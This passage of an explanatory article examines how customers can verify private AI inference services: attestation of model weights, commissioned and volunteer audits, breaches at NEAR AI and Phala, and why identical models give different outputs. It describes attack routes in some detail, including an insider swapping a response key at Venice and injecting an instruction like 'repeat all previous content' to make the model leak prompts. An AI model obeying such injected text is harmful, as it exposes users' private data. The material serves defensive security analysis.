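Tinfoil comes closest to what the customer in the running example wants, because its measured configuration includes the root hash of the weights. If the model is open, an outsider can download the developer's files, pack them onto a disk image as Tinfoil does, and calculate the root hash. If the two hashes match and the machine's protections work, the customer knows the service loaded those weights. Someone still has to check the software's precision settings.

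NEAR AI's public files can also reveal a model's precision. Miller links to one whose name includes "GLM-5.3-Flash", the model, and "W4AFP8", common shorthand for 4-bit weights with 8-bit intermediate values. A customer expecting a 16-bit model would learn from the name that this service was offering a lower-precision version. But a name, unlike an enforced hash, doesn't prove which weights the machine loaded.

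Cohere's attestation report covers hardware, software and security policies. Those could include a hash of the model, but Govindassamy's description doesn't mention one. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's customers will receive any evidence about the weights. A customer of either service could have strong evidence that nobody else can read the prompt and still have to rely on the company's word for which model answers it.

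Apple's design protects model files from tampering the same way it protects code, so a server should reject a model that an intruder has altered. But Apple promised to log measurements of code, and did not say in its announcement that replacing a model would create a new log entry. The device's encrypted request specifies a model, but this doesn't show which model the server runs. Outsiders can run the published server software, but Apple's research tools use demonstration models, so these tests can't show how the production models behave.

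The question has become more pressing since Apple began using technology from Google's Gemini models in its own models. A commenter quoted by InfoQ worried that Apple Intelligence might become "a privacy-polished frontend for Gemini". Verifying the software around the model can't show how much of the model came from Google. Even a logged hash of the weights would show only when Apple replaced a model, not where the model came from.

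## Who has reviewed these services, and what did they find or miss?

In the running example, the customer can now confirm that the machine runs release 12, that release 12 was built from the published source, and that other customers get the same release. These checks would still pass if release 12 contained a few lines that sent every prompt to a stranger. A matching hash therefore protects the customer only if someone competent has examined that software.

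### What different kinds of release let a reviewer do

Open-source software gives reviewers the most freedom because they can read it, build it, change it and share the result. For instance, a reviewer could make dstack print the name of every file it opens, then run the altered version to see where a prompt goes.

Some companies publish source code only for inspection, as Apple does with parts of PCC. A researcher can look for mistakes in the program that filters a server's logs, but can't build the whole server.

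A reviewer given only a binary release can run the software, watch what it does and study its machine instructions, but may miss a small malicious change. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how an insider at Meta could alter the boot loader to compare only the first 4 bytes of a file's hash instead of all 32. The machine would still start normally in every ordinary test, but the insider would need only about $2^{32}$ (4.3 billion) attempts to make a malicious start-up file that the boot loader would accept, which is feasible on ordinary computers. A reviewer with the source code could see this change in a line or two.

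WhatsApp keeps the model weights and prompts for its Private Processing service secret but puts their hashes in a public log. Reviewers under contract can examine the files, but outsiders have to rely on those reviewers to know what a logged hash stands for.

### Apple's research tools and audits

Apple offers researchers a Virtual Research Environment that runs on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, a researcher can use it to list PCC's releases, check that the log is consistent, start a release in a virtual machine and send it test requests. The environment includes the first virtual Secure Enclave available to researchers.

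Apple also pays $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, such as accidental disclosure of user data. Rewards this large can justify an expert spending months analyzing binaries. But the categories SecurityWeek mentions concern privacy and break-ins, so someone who showed that Apple had served a smaller model without disclosing it might earn nothing.

Researchers can't see from the software how Apple sets up and guards its servers, so Apple commissions SOC 3 reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether its controls worked over the previous twelve months. Apple issues one each quarter. The reports cover how Apple prepares the servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information in them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports offer no evidence about which model answers. The latest report listed in July 2026 runs to April 30, before Apple announced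 the expansion to Google Cloud.

### Four commissioned audits

Meta, Google and Phala have hired security companies to look for flaws. Hess and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's service for Trail of Bits. NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries (*Public Report*, 2025) and Google's Private AI Compute (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, 2025). zkSecurity reviewed dstack for Phala. The news site CyberInsider reported the effort figure for NCC Group's WhatsApp review, and heise online's *Writing Help* reported the number of findings.

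| Review | What the reviewers examined | Period in 2025 | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, WhatsApp | Design, infrastructure, client and server code | February | 6 people, 12 engineer-weeks | 28, of which 8 high severity |
| NCC Group, WhatsApp | The message summarization service | From late January | 115 person-days | 21 |
| Anderson and colleagues, Google | Architecture and selected components | April to September | 10 people, 100 person-days | 11, none high |
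| zkSecurity, dstack | Low-level libraries and the operating-system image | May 26 to June 13 | 2 people | 14, of which 1 high |

The reviewers examined different things, so these numbers can't be used to rank the services. NCC Group's review for Google excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates the virtual machines. Several of the most serious flaws in WhatsApp's service were in that layer.

### WhatsApp

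Hess and colleagues had Meta's full source code and access to its deployed machines. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several ways such an attacker could have defeated the attestation:

- The machine read a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could add a setting that made the machine load malicious code, and the attestation would still be valid.
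- The measurement left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A false table could define a fake device with access to protected memory.
- WhatsApp's client sent no nonce, so someone who had broken into one machine could reuse its attestation and keys indefinitely.
- The client trusted the firmware version that the chip reported, without checking it against AMD's certificate.

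The audit also found that the servers did not check the GPU's attestation, and that clients would accept a release from an unmonitored test log.

Two other findings concern the weights. Before loading a model, the server checked that its hash was in the public log, but the service started even if this check failed. Meta fixed that. The second problem, which is still open, is that the logged hash covers the contents of a model's files in alphabetical order of their names, but not the names themselves. An insider could log a real model along with an extra file that the server ignores, and later rename the files so that the server loads the extra file as the model and the hash still matches. Meta replied that its code reviews and access controls make such an attack less feasible.

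Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight unfixed that the auditors rated low or informational. Two of the partly fixed problems were rated high severity. Clients cannot be fully sure that a machine belongs to Meta, and outsiders cannot rebuild the software. One of the unfixed problems is that clients still rely on Cloudflare to run the log honestly. Meta responds that two separate organizations would have to cooperate to cheat.

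The fixed system differed from the one Hess and colleagues had studied for a month, because one of Meta's fixes was to replace its model-serving software with vLLM. The auditors had only five engineer-days to check all the fixes, and their original review had not comprehensively analyzed the open-source software beneath the model.

### Google

NCC Group's reviewers depended more on Google's cooperation. They had no permission to check for themselves whether a crash would save users' data, so Google crashed three programs during a screen-share to show that it didn't. They also checked only lightly more than 370 internal services that the system can contact.

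Anderson and colleagues explain that the phone doesn't check an attestation. It encrypts the request with a key built into its software, and Google's key store decrypts for a server only after another Google system, Borg Prime, has checked that server's attestation. This would be hard for a single rogue employee to defeat, but Google as an organization could make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copied users' data.

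The reviewers consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. That argument is good for the chips but weaker for the software. If the phone connected only to servers running publicly logged releases, as Apple's devices do, Google would at least have to leave a public trace of the modified server.

Google publishes hashes of the service's programs, but at the time of the review, only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify whether someone had compromised the service. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and to extend its bug bounty to the service. Google has described the audit as validating that the design meets strict privacy and security guidelines. That description omits how much the conclusion depends on trusting Google.

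### dstack

zkSecurity's most serious finding was that dstack had built its virtual firmware in a configuration that trusts the operator's software, the very thing TDX is meant to guard against. The production image also contained a tool that would let the operator read and write any file if it ever started. dstack's developers fixed both problems. zkSecurity recommended separate audits of the key server and of the library that verifies Intel's attestations.

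Phala's *Security Audit Report* tells customers that zkSecurity has independently validated the security of Phala Cloud. The audit covered specific versions of parts of two code repositories, not how Phala runs its service. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that every Phala-hosted model on the service RedPill ran dstack's development image, which let the operator install a key for remote login. Customers using those models missed much of the benefit of zkSecurity's work, which had helped harden the production image.

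### How volunteers look for back doors

Miller knows of no other professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service run on, and no bug bounty that covers such providers. Volunteers do most of the checking by collecting the attestation evidence, comparing it with the public source code, and looking for anything the host can change without the attestation showing it.

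In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) audited Venice, which sells access to models that run on other companies' machines. For some models, the customer's software encrypts the prompt to a gateway in a TEE run by Phala, which passes it to a router and then to a machine with a GPU. Bednar spent a few days checking this chain and confirmed the evidence as far as the second machine.

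Bednar then listed six gaps in a post under the name Juraj (2026). Among them:

- The gateway's start-up script can install a remote-login key for the administrator account. The key arrives as an encrypted setting, so the attestation can't show whether anyone installed one.
- If the next machine fails its attestation check, the gateway records the failure but sends the prompt anyway.
- The gateway compiles its program at start-up with the help of stored files that nobody has measured.
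- Nobody has measured the serving software on the GPU machine, so it could log prompts.

The measurements also leave out the model's weights. Bednar set this aside as a question of correctness, because a swapped model gives worse answers but does not leak the prompt. Most of these reviews also prioritize keeping prompts private, so a customer learns little from them about which model is answering.

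The registry reports one exception. On May 5, 2026, a client detected a silent substitution by comparing the model name in the evidence with the name the customer had requested. The customer had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1, but the service, apparently NEAR AI's, was running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The cause may have been innocent, such as an old name redirected to a newer model, but the customer would not have known about the change without this check.

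Volunteers can also find a problem without preventing an attack. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July 2026, dozens in all. According to Miller, teemoon noted in August that some control functions in the model-serving software required no password. In September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching those functions. Attackers used the functions in November. teemoon had missed the flaw in the proxy that let the attackers through and the function that let them run code.

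### The Venice flaw

Venice tells customers that only the TEE can decrypt their encrypted prompts. The answer must also be encrypted, so the customer's software sends its own public key for the TEE to use. The software put that key in a header outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrote the header on every request.

An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its server, could therefore have replaced the customer's key with their own, read the answer, then encrypted it again with the customer's real key and passed it on. The customer would have seen no obvious sign of this. The security researcher KTibow, who reported the flaw in November 2026, pointed out that Venice or Phala could also insert an instruction such as "repeat all previous content", which would make the answer reveal the customer's prompts too. Miller describes this as something an insider could do, not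 as an attack anyone has observed.

Attestation could not have exposed the problem, because the software in the TEE worked as its published code specified. In May, one of Venice's encrypted models had passed all of the registry's required checks, though according to the registry, passing does not prove privacy.

Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had covered the same code and missed the flaw. In August, Bednar had concluded that Venice as a company could not read customers' prompts. Bednar's list of gaps covers the prompt's path to the GPU, but the flaw concerned the answer's path back. Putting the customer's key inside the encrypted request, so that nobody could change one without the other, would have prevented the swap.

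### What AI has changed

AI tools let one volunteer attempt an audit that might otherwise need a team. Bednar used Qwen 3.8-Max for the Venice audit and Claude Opus 5 to verify the results. Miller has published instructions for AI agents, *Auditing a project*, which separate the shared platform from the small program that a developer adds to it. An agent can then concentrate on the small program instead of reviewing the platform again each time. This saves a lot of work, but any flaw in the platform affects every project built on it.

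AI also helps attackers, and Miller links it to a recent wave of both exploits and research on AI providers. In the Venice audit, two models and an experienced person found six gaps but missed the flaw in the answer's key, which is a reason not to rely too much on AI. We can't tell from one case how often AI-assisted reviews miss something, and none of these reviewers measured it.

### Public code or paid auditors

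Publishing code lets anyone examine it, including people the provider would never have hired. KTibow needed no contract with Venice, and teemoon followed NEAR AI's releases for months without asking permission. But publishing code doesn't ensure that enough people read it carefully, or that the provider acts on what they find. The Venice flaw, for example, remained through at least eight months of public review.

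Paid auditors get private code, working machines and time. Trail of Bits found eight high-severity problems in WhatsApp's service before the public could use it, and outsiders with only the binaries would probably have taken much longer to find some of them. However, the client decides what the auditors examine, and their findings apply to the software as it was at the time of the audit.

The evidence supports using both, with a review of each release. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta set a maximum delay between logging a new image and publishing it. If Meta has to keep a security fix secret for longer, they suggest it hire an independent reviewer to examine the change and publicly attest to the result.

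## What can a measurement taken at start-up not tell you?

Suppose the machine in the running example starts release 12 at 9 a.m., and its measurement matches the reference value. At noon an intruder uses a bug in the serving software to run another program on the machine. A customer who asks for evidence at 1 p.m. will still get a newly signed report with the right measurement, because the hardware recorded that measurement at 9 a.m.

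A start-up measurement identifies the software that a machine loaded. It doesn't show what the machine has done since, or whether the software was sound. jer and extro acknowledge that the evidence for their own service shows that a machine is running the build they published, but that nothing monitors what the software does afterward. For example, their model server keeps saved data from recent prompts until newer data replaces it or the machine restarts. The attestation stays valid the whole time, although a customer might expect the service to have discarded the prompt.

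In November 2026, intruders broke into two companies that sell AI services based on TEEs. At one, the attestation was correct but did not help. At the other, the breached server was not using the protection.

### The intrusion at NEAR AI

NEAR AI runs some of its models with SGLang, an open-source program that does the same job as vLLM. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed on November 9 that an intruder had used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers.

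Miller explains how this was possible. SGLang has a control function that replaces a model's weights while the server is running. The function rebuilds program objects from the data it receives, so malicious data can make it run code. Operators are supposed to protect the function with an administrator password, but NEAR AI never set one and relied on its own proxy to block outside requests. The proxy had a flaw, and between November 6 and 8 the intruder got a request through the proxy to one of SGLang's control functions and ran malicious code.

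Anyone could have seen from NEAR AI's public configuration files that the password was missing, and teemoon had seen it by August. Customers could not have learned this from the attestation, because the machine had started the published software with the published settings.

According to NEAR AI, the intruder could have watched requests on that server on November 8, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also used the server to reach less protected systems. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, and some users' plan and balance details, from a system behind Private Chat, a discontinued product. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE. Two customers' access keys appeared in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or files.

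NEAR AI revoked all sessions and administrator credentials, fixed SGLang on every inference server, and notified the users whose accounts or agents it knew the intruder had accessed. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that, by November 10, the company had not said which versions of SGLang had the flaw or whether it had told the people whose requests passed through the server. The browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats in a TEE operated by NEAR AI, and NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of them. Saved attestations can't settle such questions, because they would look the same whether or not an intruder was on the server.

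The incident also matters to customers who care mainly about which model answers. The exposed function existed to replace weights, so an intruder could have used it to load a different model without changing the start-up measurement. Someone who can run code inside the server can also change its answers. NEAR AI's report describes stolen data and does not mention altered replies.

NEAR AI was running SGLang, which had a record of similar problems. Orca Security had found two flaws in it that let anyone with network access run code without logging in, if the server exposed certain features. *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities including RCE, data exfiltration, and credential disclosure*, an advisory from the security coordination center CERT/CC reposted on thenote.app, described six critical flaws, some of which could expose a model's weights. CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with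 SGLang's maintainers without success, and no fixes were available at the time. NEAR AI has not published an identifier for the flaw in its incident, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was one of these.

### The bypassed protection at Phala

Phala sells a service in which a TEE protects customers' prompts from Phala itself. But according to Miller, the server that an intruder breached in November was running in a developer bypass mode. Such modes let developers test software without the usual checks. The intruder also had to break into a system outside the TEE. Miller, citing Phala's incident report, identifies this system as Phala's monitoring dashboard. He argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

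There had been warnings. Miller reports that Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already found production traffic at Phala passing through software left in bypass mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* had reported that Phala's models ran dstack's development image, and that Phala could fix this by switching to the production version, without changing its applications.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removal of three providers on November 22 and linked to Phala's preliminary incident report. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, OpenRouter had not named the three by December 1. Miller, citing a social media post, writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the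 month before November 11, and sent none after that date.

The announcement followed the Dragos study that used fake keys to detect stolen prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) does not name the breached providers, so nobody can match the study's details to Phala with confidence. In the largest breach, the thief had copied even requests that the provider rejected before any model ran (*The Hacker News' OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026), so the thief was probably copying traffic as it first arrived. If a provider decrypts prompts at that point, outside a TEE, attesting the GPU machines further along won't protect the prompts.

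If the evidence shows that a server is in bypass mode, a client can refuse to send it a prompt. But a customer who goes through OpenRouter has no direct encrypted session with Phala's machine, so an ordinary client has nothing to check. Phala could also have removed the bypass from its production software. That would have made production faults harder to investigate, but nobody could have left the bypass on by mistake.

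### What a machine loads or reads later

A server reads its weights after it starts, and a model file can contain more than numbers. The Hacker News' *SGLang CVE-2026-5760 (CVSS 9.8) Enables RCE via Malicious GGUF Model Files* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious file in GGUF, a common model format, run code on the server. A hash can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released, but it would still match if the publisher had put the malicious content there.

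Some models also come with their own program code. vLLM has a setting to refuse such code, but Security Unlocked's *the mental model is the vulnerability* reports that two files in versions 0.10.1 to 0.17.x ignored it. A provider could have set vLLM to refuse the code and included that setting in the measurement, and the server could still have run the code. A reviewer who read only the configuration would have wrongly concluded that the code could not run.

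Other problems come from inputs that the measurement leaves out. WhatsApp's service had two, a settings file and the tables describing the machine's hardware, and Trail of Bits explains how Meta fixed each one. The server now rejects settings that contain unexpected characters or could load outside code. Meta also wrote a new boot loader that checks the hardware tables' signatures, so tampering with the tables changes the measurement. Measuring an input gives stronger protection than checking it, since a check has to anticipate every dangerous value, but measuring it also means that every legitimate edit changes the measurement.

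### Systems outside the protected machine

In an earlier incident, in June 2026, an attacker exploited the website interface that Phala's customers use to manage their virtual machines. Phala explains that some functions did not check who owned a machine, so a user could edit any of them. The attacker replaced the start-up scripts on other customers' machines with one that copied their secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted the machine and ran the script. In its *Security incident notice* (2026), Phala told affected customers to replace their machines and any secrets stored in encrypted settings.

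Phala says the attack did not affect the attestation chain. According to the registry, the measurement of Phala's model servers includes their start-up scripts. If the measurements of these customers' machines did too, the malicious script would have changed them. But a changed measurement doesn't stop anything unless a client or key server compares it with an approved value and refuses to continue if the two differ. The attack affected machines that used Phala's ordinary key service, but not those whose keys were controlled through a blockchain.

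The security company Cure53 (2026) audited ExpressVPN's AI service and found a similar weakness. A flaw in a component outside the TEE could let someone alter the TEE's configuration. Cure53 also found that the service was not verifying the signatures on its attestations. It rated both problems high severity.

### An old release or the wrong machine

A genuine machine may run a release that its developers have already replaced. For example, the old image that jer and extro's app still accepts has two known security flaws, one in its kernel and one in the way the model server loads media. If the company withdrew the image immediately, users who had not updated might lose service.

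Firmware creates the same choice. WhatsApp's client now reads the firmware version from AMD's signed certificate and rejects anything below a minimum set in the client, so operators have to keep their machines up to date. Phala (2026) scheduled a maintenance window in the spring for one such update to its Intel machines.

A client may also accept a genuine machine that the provider never approved. In May, NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved software for the machines behind it, and the registry found that any TDX machine with current firmware would therefore pass the gateway's check. A customer who relied on that check could not detect an unapproved machine, though a client with its own list could.

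Even a careful client may verify one machine and send its data to another. Tying the session to a key in the attestation prevents a simple relay only if nobody has stolen that key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attacks that divert a connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented them. WhatsApp's service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast were among the affected systems.

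Attestation identifies software better than it identifies a particular server. Meta now addresses this by publishing the identities of its authorized machines in outside logs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes another approach, Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud operator. The post reports that Google Cloud's attestations contain no real endorsement of this kind for TDX or SEV-SNP. Under Proof of Cloud, customers would have to trust the witnesses, but they could then reject a machine that an unknown person runs at home.

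### A broken chip

All these checks depend on the processor. If attackers extract its signing key, they can produce a valid report for any software. Reproducible builds, public logs and hashes of the weights then offer no protection, because only that report connects them to the running machine. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a physical attack that uses a device between the processor and its memory to replay old encrypted data. The attacker must also control the server, as a dishonest operator already does.

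### Recording what happens after start-up

A provider can use a runtime register, such as RTMR[3] on a TDX machine, to record each new model before the server loads it. The earlier toy register (multiply by 7, add the item, keep the last two digits) stood at 91 after start-up:

| Event | Item added | Register |
|---|---|---|
| The machine finishes starting | None | 91 |
| The server loads model A | 20 | 57 |
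| The server replaces it with model B | 33 | 32 |
| An intruder loads model C without recording it | None | 32 |

A client that expects model A will reject the value 32. But the register can't reveal the intruder's change, because the intruder controlled the software that should have recorded it. The intruder can't erase earlier entries without restarting the machine, so a runtime register works best for recording changes that honest software makes, or the first step of an attack.

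Linux can do this for individual files through a feature called the Integrity Measurement Architecture, which IBM researchers described in 2004. Depending on its settings, the kernel hashes each program or file before using it and adds the hash to a register and a log. It can also refuse files without an approved signature. This gives a client far more detail. But a server may use thousands of files and load them in a slightly different order each time, so the final register value varies and the client has to compare every log entry with a list of approved hashes. The feature also misses malicious code that arrives in a network request and runs in memory without being saved as a file.

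Repeated attestation can reveal a break-in only if the evidence can change. If a machine is measured only at start-up, a new report made an hour after a break-in will contain the same measurements as before. The new report can still show that the client is not looking at old evidence. Meta now includes a random value from the client's connection in every WhatsApp report, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once would have to break in again or remain inside.

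Regular restarts can remove an intruder whose code exists only in memory. But reloading the example model's weights takes more than a minute, and the provider needs other machines to answer customers in the meantime. If the provider hasn't fixed the flaw the intruder used, the intruder can also return afterward.

### Giving an intruder less to work with

A read-only image prevents lasting changes to the system's files. jer and extro use one, and have removed remote login and every other way to run commands on the machine. This makes the measurement more informative, because staff can't quietly install something after start-up. However, fixing even a small mistake requires a new image and new reference values, and engineers can't log in to investigate a fault.

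The operating system can also block new executable code by making each part of memory either writable or executable, but not both, and by running only programs from the measured image. An intruder then can't simply write a program into memory and start it. These restrictions are hard to apply to AI serving software because it often compiles GPU kernels while running. The provider would have to compile them all in advance, which might slow the service. Much of the software is also written in Python. The Python interpreter reads programs as data, so an intruder may be able to run a new Python program without creating any executable memory.

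Programmers can prevent another large group of flaws by using memory-safe languages such as Rust, which stop a program from accidentally reading or writing outside its assigned memory. These languages are valuable for network proxies and for the code that checks attestations. But rewriting GPU drivers and mathematical libraries would be a huge job, and it would not have fixed the weakness at NEAR AI. Python already prevents most memory errors, but it can't stop a program from deliberately running outside data as code, or make an operator set a password.

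A smaller trusted computing base would have helped more. If a server always runs one model, the provider can remove the function for replacing weights. The provider can also put the program that decrypts prompts in a separate TEE from the large program that runs the model, although the model server still has to see the prompt. Each removal leaves less code to review and attack. But the provider then has to maintain its own version of SGLang or vLLM and adapt it whenever the original changes. Setting the password would have taken NEAR AI far less work, so it makes sense to check ordinary security settings before building elaborate defenses.

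Trail of Bits adds that Meta would have found many of the flaws in WhatsApp's service if it had tested what happens when something goes wrong. Such a test might give the client an expired attestation, or start a server with a false hardware table, and confirm that the system refuses to continue. Providers can run these tests on every release. For a problem like Phala's, a test could put a production server in bypass mode and confirm that no customer traffic reaches it.

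### Attesting a property instead of a hash

Customers usually care about a hash only as evidence that the server does not store prompts, or that it uses the promised model at the promised precision. A hash is awkward evidence for this because it changes even if a developer only corrects a spelling mistake, and a researcher can discover a serious flaw in the code without the hash changing.

In 2004, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed attesting properties instead. In a common version, a trusted examiner studies a release and signs a certificate linking its measurement to a property, such as "does not write prompts to disk." The client checks the machine's attestation and the certificate, and accepts any release certified as having the property. It could accept both release 12 and release 13 without being updated.

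The approach could also keep the provider's software secret, because cryptographic protocols let a machine prove it is running one of the certified releases without revealing which one. This would appeal to companies with closed models, which don't want to publish their serving software. Sadeghi and Stüble were also concerned about discrimination, since a company that can see which software its customers run can refuse to deal with those who use a competitor's.

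But the customer now has to trust the examiner. If a careful reviewer had certified in October that outsiders could not reach the control functions on NEAR AI's servers, the certificate would have been wrong. The examiner also has to withdraw certificates when someone finds a flaw, and clients have to learn of the withdrawal quickly. If the protocol hides which release a machine is running, it also needs a way to exclude releases whose certificates have been withdrawn.

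A mathematical proof about the software could reduce this dependence on judgment. No method can decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, but people can prove properties of particular programs. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of a small operating-system kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines long, matched its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. AI systems that write proofs should reduce that effort, but an AI server includes millions of lines of code, some of it from companies that don't publish their source. Someone also has to define the property correctly, because a server proven not to write prompts to disk could still send them over the network.

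Other researchers have tried to attest a program's behavior as it runs. C-FLAT, a system that Tigist Abera and colleagues presented in 2016, records the path a program takes through its instructions, so that a verifier can recognize a path the program should never take. They demonstrated it on the software for a syringe pump, which is small enough for a verifier to work out the permitted paths. An AI server handles many requests at once and has far more paths, and recording them all would slow it down. The method can also miss an attack that changes only data. If an intruder replaced the model's weights, the server could take the same path and give different answers.

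## When do two servers count as running the same model?

A server can also give different answers without any change to its weights. Suppose the provider in the running example has two machines that both run release 12 with the published weights, and every hash matches. A customer sets the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0, so the software always picks the most probable token. The customer sends both machines the same question and gets two different replies. Before accusing the provider of cheating, the customer needs to know how much replies can differ between servers running the same code and weights.

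### Why identical weights give different text

Many models calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 256 + 1 \;\to\; 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 256 + 2 \;\to\; 258.$$

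GPUs usually store running totals in a more precise format and round them at the end, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. A language model sums lists of thousands of numbers many times for every token.

The order depends partly on the GPU kernel that does the sum. One kernel may add a list from beginning to end, while another may split it into four pieces, add up each piece on a different part of the chip, and then combine the four totals. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice often depends on the batch size, which is how much work from different requests the server is processing together. With few requests, much of the GPU would sit idle unless several parts shared each sum. The order also depends on the number of GPUs. The example model is too large for a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the provider divides many of the sums among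 several GPUs, and using four GPUs produces different partial totals than using eight.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that answers vary because the number of other customers using the server varies, which changes the batch size and so the order in which numbers are added. The paper disputes the common explanation that answers vary because a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. When the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched bit for bit.

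Most of the resulting differences are too small to affect the text. But if two tokens have probabilities of 40.01% and 39.99%, a rounding error can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a busy server. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they diverged almost completely.

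In 2025, Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured whether server load affects a model's accuracy. They gave two models the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at three levels of load. Load alone changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. It changed Llama-3.1-70B's text on 484 problems and its final answer on 16. Each model's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A customer comparing replies word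 by word would see many differences, even though the service was about as accurate.

### Making a server repeat itself

A provider can remove this variation by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' replies were identical. These kernels are slower, however. A job that took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with a better one.

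vLLM and SGLang now both offer modes of this kind, but these can slow down everyone on the server. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to 415. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such kernels can cut a server's output by as much as 74%.

Newer methods slow the server much less. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens with its fast kernels, then recompute recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and roll back if any differ. Only requests that need repeatability go through this check. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the software from choosing among them according to the batch. After tuning for the expected traffic, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The deterministic modes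 built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

A mode that handles batch size may still miss other sources of variation. A server can process a long prompt in one piece or several, and can reuse work from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied all of these. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched bit for bit in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes failed some comparisons of every kind, and vLLM's matched in none of the 90 that split the prompt differently. Qin and colleagues then built a server with a computer-checked proof that its scheduling and reuse of earlier work don't affect the output. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes.

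A provider can therefore offer repeatable answers today, but only for a particular combination of model, hardware and software. For example, the system by Xin and colleagues does not guarantee the same output if the provider changes the number of GPUs that share the sums.

### Choices that change the model's behavior

If computers did exact arithmetic, batch size and kernels would not affect a model's output, but other choices would still change the probabilities it gives to possible replies.

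| Choice | Would it change the output distribution under exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|
| Batch size, kernels, number of GPUs | No |
| Reusing work from an earlier request with the same beginning | No |
| Speculative decoding with a proper check | No |
| Speculative decoding without the check | Yes |
| Fewer bits for the weights or the cache | Yes |
| Fewer active experts | Yes |
| A different chat template or hidden system prompt | Usually |
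| A shorter context | Yes, for conversations over the limit |
| A smaller reasoning budget | Yes, when the model would have reasoned for longer |
| Different sampling settings | Yes |

In speculative decoding, a fast method, often a small model, drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is quicker than having the large model write them one by one. With the right rule for accepting drafts, the replies have exactly the large model's distribution, although rounding can still change which drafts pass. A provider that skipped the check would be selling the drafts as the large model's output.

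Many large models are mixtures of experts, which means they contain many groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A provider can save computation by using fewer experts per token than the developer intended. Even on an honest server, the experts used for a token may vary, which is a bigger change than a rounding error. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that if a server limits how many tokens each expert can take, other customers' requests can affect which experts process a given token.

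A provider can quantize a model's weights and also its cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell a 4-bit copy of a model from the original using 300 tokens of output. They could detect an 8-bit cache for Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens. These results show that quantization measurably changes the output, but they don't show how much worse the answers are.

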